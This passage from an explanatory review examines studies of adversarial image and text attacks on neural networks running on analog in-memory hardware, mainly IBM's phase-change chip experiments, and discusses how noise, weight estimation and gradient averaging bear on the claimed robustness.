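*Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that is even closer to an attack. It simulates realistic noise in the forward pass but leaves it out when computing the gradient in the backward pass. Roy and colleagues' attacker split the calculation in the same way but used the gradient to change the image instead of the weights. The training method improved accuracy on image classification by up to 5.3% over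 standard noise-aware training.

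## Attacks tested on a phase-change memory chip

A simulated crossbar contains only the errors programmed into it. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier running on a physical chip, which they describe as the first such experiment on analog in-memory hardware. They published a journal version in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. They all work at IBM, which built the chip, and they conclude that its random noise makes it more robust to attack than digital hardware, without added overhead.

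### Errors that stay and errors that change

The tests used the chip that Le Gallo and colleagues described, which has 256 × 256 crossbars of phase-change devices. The chip multiplies the matrices for a small ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Digital circuits and software do everything else in floating point, the high-precision number format that engineers usually use to train networks.

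*Programming noise* is the error left over when the chip sets a device's conductance. It happens once and then stays. *Read noise* is a fluctuation in the conductance itself, so it differs from one multiplication to the next. If a device should have a conductance of 80 microsiemens, programming might leave it at 78, and three readings might then give 77.7, 78.4 and 78.1. Amplifiers and other circuits at the end of each column add *output noise*, which also changes from reading to reading. One column therefore computes

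$$y = \sum_j (w_j + p_j + r_j)\,x_j + o$$

where $w_j$ is the intended weight, $x_j$ is the input, $p_j$ is the programming error, $r_j$ is the read noise and $o$ is the output noise.

The first two errors are multiplied by the input, so their effect depends on what the chip is classifying. Suppose a column has 256 weights, each with an independent error of about 0.01. The errors typically change the result by 0.016 if every input is 0.1 and by 0.08 if every input is 0.5, while output noise is the same size in both cases.

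Conductance also drifts downwards over time. In a simulation of this chip, accuracy fell from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week.

### Five versions of one network

Lammie and colleagues compared five platforms. Four use weights from *hardware-aware training*, which adds random errors to the weights during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.08, taken from measurements of the hardware.

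| Platform | Weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point software | Original | 88.42% |
| Floating-point software | Hardware-aware | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital accelerator | Hardware-aware, rounded to 4 bits | 86.56% |
| Simulated model of the chip | Hardware-aware | 84.85% |
| The chip | Hardware-aware | 84.31% |

The chip is 4.11 percentage points less accurate than the original network and 2.25 points less accurate than the digital accelerator. The accelerator is the fairest comparison because it starts from the same retrained weights and also has limited precision.

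The chip model adds Gaussian noise fitted to measured programming, read and output errors. It treats the converters as ideal 8-bit devices and omits other errors as negligible. Its accuracy is within about half a percentage point of the chip's.

### Counting successful attacks

To allow for the chip's lower clean accuracy, Lammie and colleagues use the *adversarial success rate*:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{images classified correctly before the edit and wrongly after it}}{\text{images classified correctly before the edit}}$$

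An attack's success rate is measured only on images that the chip classifies correctly without the attack. If the chip classifies 8,431 of 10,000 images correctly and an attack changes its answer on 4,000 of those, the success rate is 4,000/8,431, or 47.4%.

Lammie and colleagues attacked the floating-point network at several stages of its training to check that this measure does not depend on clean accuracy. While clean accuracy rose from 64% to 88%, the success rate of one PGD attack stayed between 85% and 86.3%. The success rate was lower, at 77%, only after the first pass through the training data, when the network classified 22% of images correctly.

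The attack success rate includes some errors caused by noise, which makes the chip look slightly easier to fool than it is. Suppose the chip classifies an unedited image correctly in four readings out of five. If the first reading is correct, the second still has a one in five chance of being wrong, and that error would count as a successful attack even if nobody had edited the image.

### Three attacks, one line through the results

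Lammie and colleagues used PGD, Square and a second black-box attack called *OnePixel*. OnePixel searches for a very small number of pixels to recolour drastically and, despite its name, can alter more than one. A three-pixel version succeeded on about 65% of images in the check on the floating-point network.

Each attack has one setting for the size of the edit and one for the number of iterations. For OnePixel, size means the number of pixels edited. Lammie and colleagues labelled edited images by eye to find the largest settings at which a person would still give the right class. They then measured each attack's success rate over a grid of both settings.

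To make the grids for the five platforms easier to compare, the researchers plotted the attack success rate along each grid's diagonal, from the weakest combination of settings to the strongest. If the largest settings were an edit size of 8/255 and 40 iterations, for example, the midpoint would be 4/255 and 20 iterations. A lower curve means a more robust platform.

This makes the plots readable but leaves out some of the strongest attacks. Edit size is limited to keep the image recognisable, but an attacker with enough time can run as many iterations as they like. An attacker limited to edits of 4/255 would use all 40 iterations, a combination that is not on the line. Because the small edits on these curves come with few iterations, the curves may understate how much damage a small edit can do. Lammie and colleagues also left the other attack settings at the software's defaults. If these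 include a fixed step length, PGD may not have enough steps to reach the full edit size.

It is also unclear how large the edits were in the training check, because Lammie and colleagues give the PGD attack's edit size as 2 without a unit. If the unit is one step in an 8-bit pixel value, the edit is less than 1% of the brightness range. But they rescaled their images to have a standard deviation of 1, and on that scale an edit of 2 would be about half the brightness range. The results are therefore hard to compare with those for simulated crossbars at edit sizes of 1/255 or 2/255.

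### The chip had the lowest success rates

All three attacks succeeded most often against the original network, followed by the retrained network, the digital accelerator and the chip. Retraining alone reduced the success rate, which fits what Joksas and colleagues found in simulations. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced it further. Only the remaining gap, between the digital accelerator and the chip, could be due to analog hardware.

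Lammie and colleagues plot the success rates for each platform but do not tabulate them, so the ranking of the platforms is easier to read than the size of the differences between them.

Lammie and colleagues computed edits on each of the two software networks, the digital accelerator and the chip model, then tested each platform with its own edits. They tested the chip with edits computed on the chip model, so this was a transfer attack and less direct than the others.

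This may have mattered less than one would expect. The success rates on the chip were close to those on the chip model, even though the model was attacked directly. Either the model is accurate enough that edits transfer with little loss, or the direct attack on the model was weaker than it could have been, possibly because of noise in the gradient.

### Which noise protects

To find the source of the robustness, Lammie and colleagues simulated networks that each had only one kind of random noise. The noise was either in the weights or at the outputs, and it was either drawn once, like the noise from programming the chip, or redrawn repeatedly, like the noise from reading it.

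More noise makes any network less accurate, so to compare the kinds of noise fairly, they searched for the strength at which each one lowered clean accuracy by the same chosen amount. The table gives these strengths as standard deviations.

| Fall in clean accuracy | Output noise, fixed | Output noise, redrawn | Weight noise, fixed | Weight noise, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.279 | 0.285 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
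| 5% | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.470 | 0.493 | 0.166 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 0.631 | 0.665 | 0.252 | 0.240 |

Fixed and redrawn noise of the same strength reduced accuracy by about the same amount on average. But accuracy varied more between simulated devices when the noise was fixed, because each device keeps the same errors throughout.

When noise lowered accuracy by 5%, networks with output noise were harder to fool than networks with weight noise. Lammie and colleagues mixed the two kinds while keeping the drop at about 5%, and the overall attack success rate rose roughly in line with the share of weight noise. Attacks on the chip, which has both kinds, succeeded at a rate between those for networks with only one kind. Small amounts of weight noise gave only a little protection. Weight noise alone matched the chip's robustness only at a standard deviation of at least 0.125,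 which lowered accuracy by about 5%.

Lammie and colleagues conclude that the type of noise matters (whether its effect depends on the input) but its location does not. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because the effect of noise in the weights always depended on the input and the effect of noise at the outputs never did. Separating them would require another test, such as one with output noise that grows with the input.

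The success rate was almost the same whether the noise was fixed or redrawn. This is surprising because a network with fixed noise is an ordinary deterministic network with slightly different numbers in it, and there is no obvious reason for PGD to work worse on it than on the original. One possible explanation is that Lammie and colleagues computed the edits for one set of fixed errors and tested them on another, which would again make this a transfer attack. They repeated each test ten times but do not say whether the errors stayed the same between attack and test. If the errors changed, the result shows how well edits transfer between devices but is little evidence of how well an attacker who has measured the target would do.

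### Attacking with readings from the chip

Lammie and colleagues next gave the attacker full access to the chip. This hardware-in-the-loop attack first has to find out which weights the chip actually holds. As Le Gallo and colleagues had done to check the chip, they fitted a matrix to each crossbar's outputs, here for 2,000 random input vectors:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{2000} \|G x_b - \tilde{y}_b\|_2$$

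Here $x_b$ is an input vector and $\tilde{y}_b$ is the noisy output that the chip gave for it.

Fitting each column's 256 unknown weights to 2,000 readings averages out much of the noise. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is independent between readings, ordinary least squares would estimate each weight with an error about 1/42 as large as the noise in one reading. The estimated weights include the programming errors, so these errors no longer protect the chip. The estimates go out of date as the weights drift, so the attacker may need to measure again.

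A PGD attack on the chip then repeats these steps:

1. The chip classifies the image, and the attacker records the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
2. A digital copy of the network takes these recorded values and the estimated weights in place of its own.
3. The copy computes the gradient backwards in floating-point arithmetic. Where the chip rounds a value, the copy passes the gradient through as if there were no rounding.
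4. The attacker changes the image in the direction of the gradient and runs it on the chip again.

On simulated crossbars, Roy and colleagues combined a hardware forward pass with a digital backward pass in the same way, but used the intended weights instead of estimates. Lammie and colleagues also ran OnePixel, an attack that requires only the final scores, on the chip.

Each edit depends on the previous result, so the chip cannot process the steps in parallel. The attack was slow, so it was run on only 1,000 test images, 100 from each class.

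On the chip, edits made this way succeeded more often than edits made on the chip model. Access to the hardware therefore helps an attacker, and the main comparison overstated the chip's robustness. But the edits still succeeded less often than attacks made and tested on the digital accelerator, even though the attacker had measured the chip's programmed weights. This is the study's best evidence that the chip is robust. Lammie and colleagues again give the rates only in plots.

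### Averaging the gradient

Estimating the weights removes the errors that stay fixed, but the image itself still passes through a noisy chip at every step. If the attacker runs it once, the recorded values include that run's noise, and so does the gradient. *Expectation over transformation* is the standard remedy. The attacker runs the same image many times and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(\theta,x,y;\eta)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y;\eta_k)$$

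where K is the number of runs and $\eta_k$ is the noise in run k. The edit then aims to fool the chip on average instead of under one particular set of fluctuations. As with photon noise in an optical device, averaging K independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of √K.

If a pixel's true gradient is 1 and the noise in one run has a standard deviation of 3, a single run gives the correct sign 63% of the time, and an average of 25 runs gives it 95% of the time. If every pixel in a linear classifier were like this, a single FGSM step would have 26% of its full effect with one run and 90% with 25.

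Lammie and colleagues describe no such averaging. They tested each finished edit ten times, which made the reported success rates more precise but did not improve the edits. They averaged out noise in the weights by taking 2,000 readings per crossbar, but the recorded layer inputs and final scores apparently came from one run per step.

PGD already averages out some of the noise because each step uses a new reading. In the example above, a pixel that takes 25 steps would move in the right direction about 16 times and in the wrong direction about 9 times. A long attack can therefore succeed despite a noisy gradient, and extra averaging might add little. It should help most in attacks with few steps, which make up the lower part of the diagonal line.

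Lammie and colleagues included Square and OnePixel partly because these attacks don't use the gradient, so hiding it cannot stop them. Noise can still hinder them by making it harder to tell which of two edits is better. Suppose one edit lowers the margin by 0.1 more than another, and readings of the margin have a standard deviation of 0.3. A single reading of each edit ranks them correctly about 59% of the time. Averaging 25 readings of each raises this to 88%. The weaker performance of Square and OnePixel therefore does not rule out that an attacker who repeats readings could do better.

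Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation to break digital defences that rely on randomness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the protection from hardware noise as gradient obfuscation, the same kind of protection that failed in those cases. Repeating the hardware-in-the-loop attack on the phase-change chip with 1, 5 and 25 runs per step would test whether its protection fails too. If the attack's success rate rose to the rate seen on the digital accelerator, that would mean the noise only slows the attacker down.

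### How much of the robustness is inherent?

Some of the chip's robustness is probably real. It resisted three different attacks better than the digital accelerator did, and it kept part of that advantage when the attacker had measured its weights. Besides hiding the gradient, random noise can make an edit that only just crosses the class boundary fail in some readings, so the attacker needs a larger edit to succeed reliably.

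Because the chip's readings are noisy, an attacker can also benefit from submitting the same image repeatedly. If an edited image fools the chip in 30% of readings and the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 97%, assuming the noise is independent between readings. An average success rate of 30% could mean that each image fools the chip in 30% of readings, or that 30% of the images fool it every time and the rest never do, and the risk to the owner is very different in the two cases.

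Lammie and colleagues also argue that edits made for one analog chip are specific to that chip, so an attacker could not use them against many copies. Their main comparison suggests otherwise, because edits computed on a model of the chip fooled the chip about as often as they fooled the model, even though the model had its own random errors. They did not test edits from one physical chip on another, which would settle the question.

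The protection requires no extra hardware because the chip is already noisy, but it comes with lower accuracy on clean inputs. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers make the devices less noisy. They suggest that designers could add output noise on purpose, including to other kinds of accelerator. A digital chip could do this with a random number generator, so any benefit from noise would not be unique to analog hardware.

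They did not compare the chip with an adversarially trained network, because they think adversarial training takes too much computation to be practical. They accept that dedicated defences may work better. Simulations by Tao and colleagues suggest that combining adversarial training with analog hardware would not simply add the benefits of each, because adversarially trained networks lost more clean accuracy on a crossbar than ordinary networks did.

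### Larger networks, in simulation

Lammie and colleagues used the chip model to simulate two networks besides the one they ran on the chip. One classifies photographs of 10,000 species of plants and animals, with a clean accuracy of 57.66% on the chip model and 60.09% in floating-point software. All three attacks again succeeded least often on the chip model.

The other is RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, far more than the chip can hold. It had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Clean accuracy was 81.96% on the chip model and 82.69% on the digital accelerator. The attack uses gradients to replace words while trying to preserve the meaning, and it succeeded least often on the chip model.

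Some of the edited sentences would change a person's answer too. One original sentence asks whether someone wants to see historic sights and visit museums and art galleries. The edited version reads "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" It no longer implies the second sentence in the pair, which asks about historic places, museums and galleries, so a model may be right to change its answer. The edited version still scored 0.89 on an automatic similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match. The language result is therefore weaker evidence than the image results.

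### Other analog chips since 2024

A limited search up to October 2026 found no published attempt to repeat the hardware-in-the-loop attack on another analog electronic chip. Security research on such hardware has mostly dealt with other threats. The hardware section of *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of brain-inspired computing, covers leaks through signals such as power use, deliberate faults, and malicious circuits added during manufacture.

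*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) describes the closest later experiment, which attacked classifiers run on a quantum computer using 20 *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits. The smallest edit the attack found differed by only 0.003 from the theoretical minimum below which no edit can succeed, so a stronger attack could hardly have done better. The phase-change experiment has no such minimum, so its success rates measure only how well those particular attacks worked.

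*Beyond Autoregression* (2026) also measures tolerance of accidental errors, using a cluster of 16 analog chips that store weights in flash memory. The tests compare a conventional language model, which writes one word after another, with a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several rounds. Both have about 8 billion parameters. The diffusion model tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise. The tests did not include edited inputs, but they produced a noise model calibrated against the chips' own multiplication errors. An attacker could use this noise model as Lammie and colleagues used theirs.
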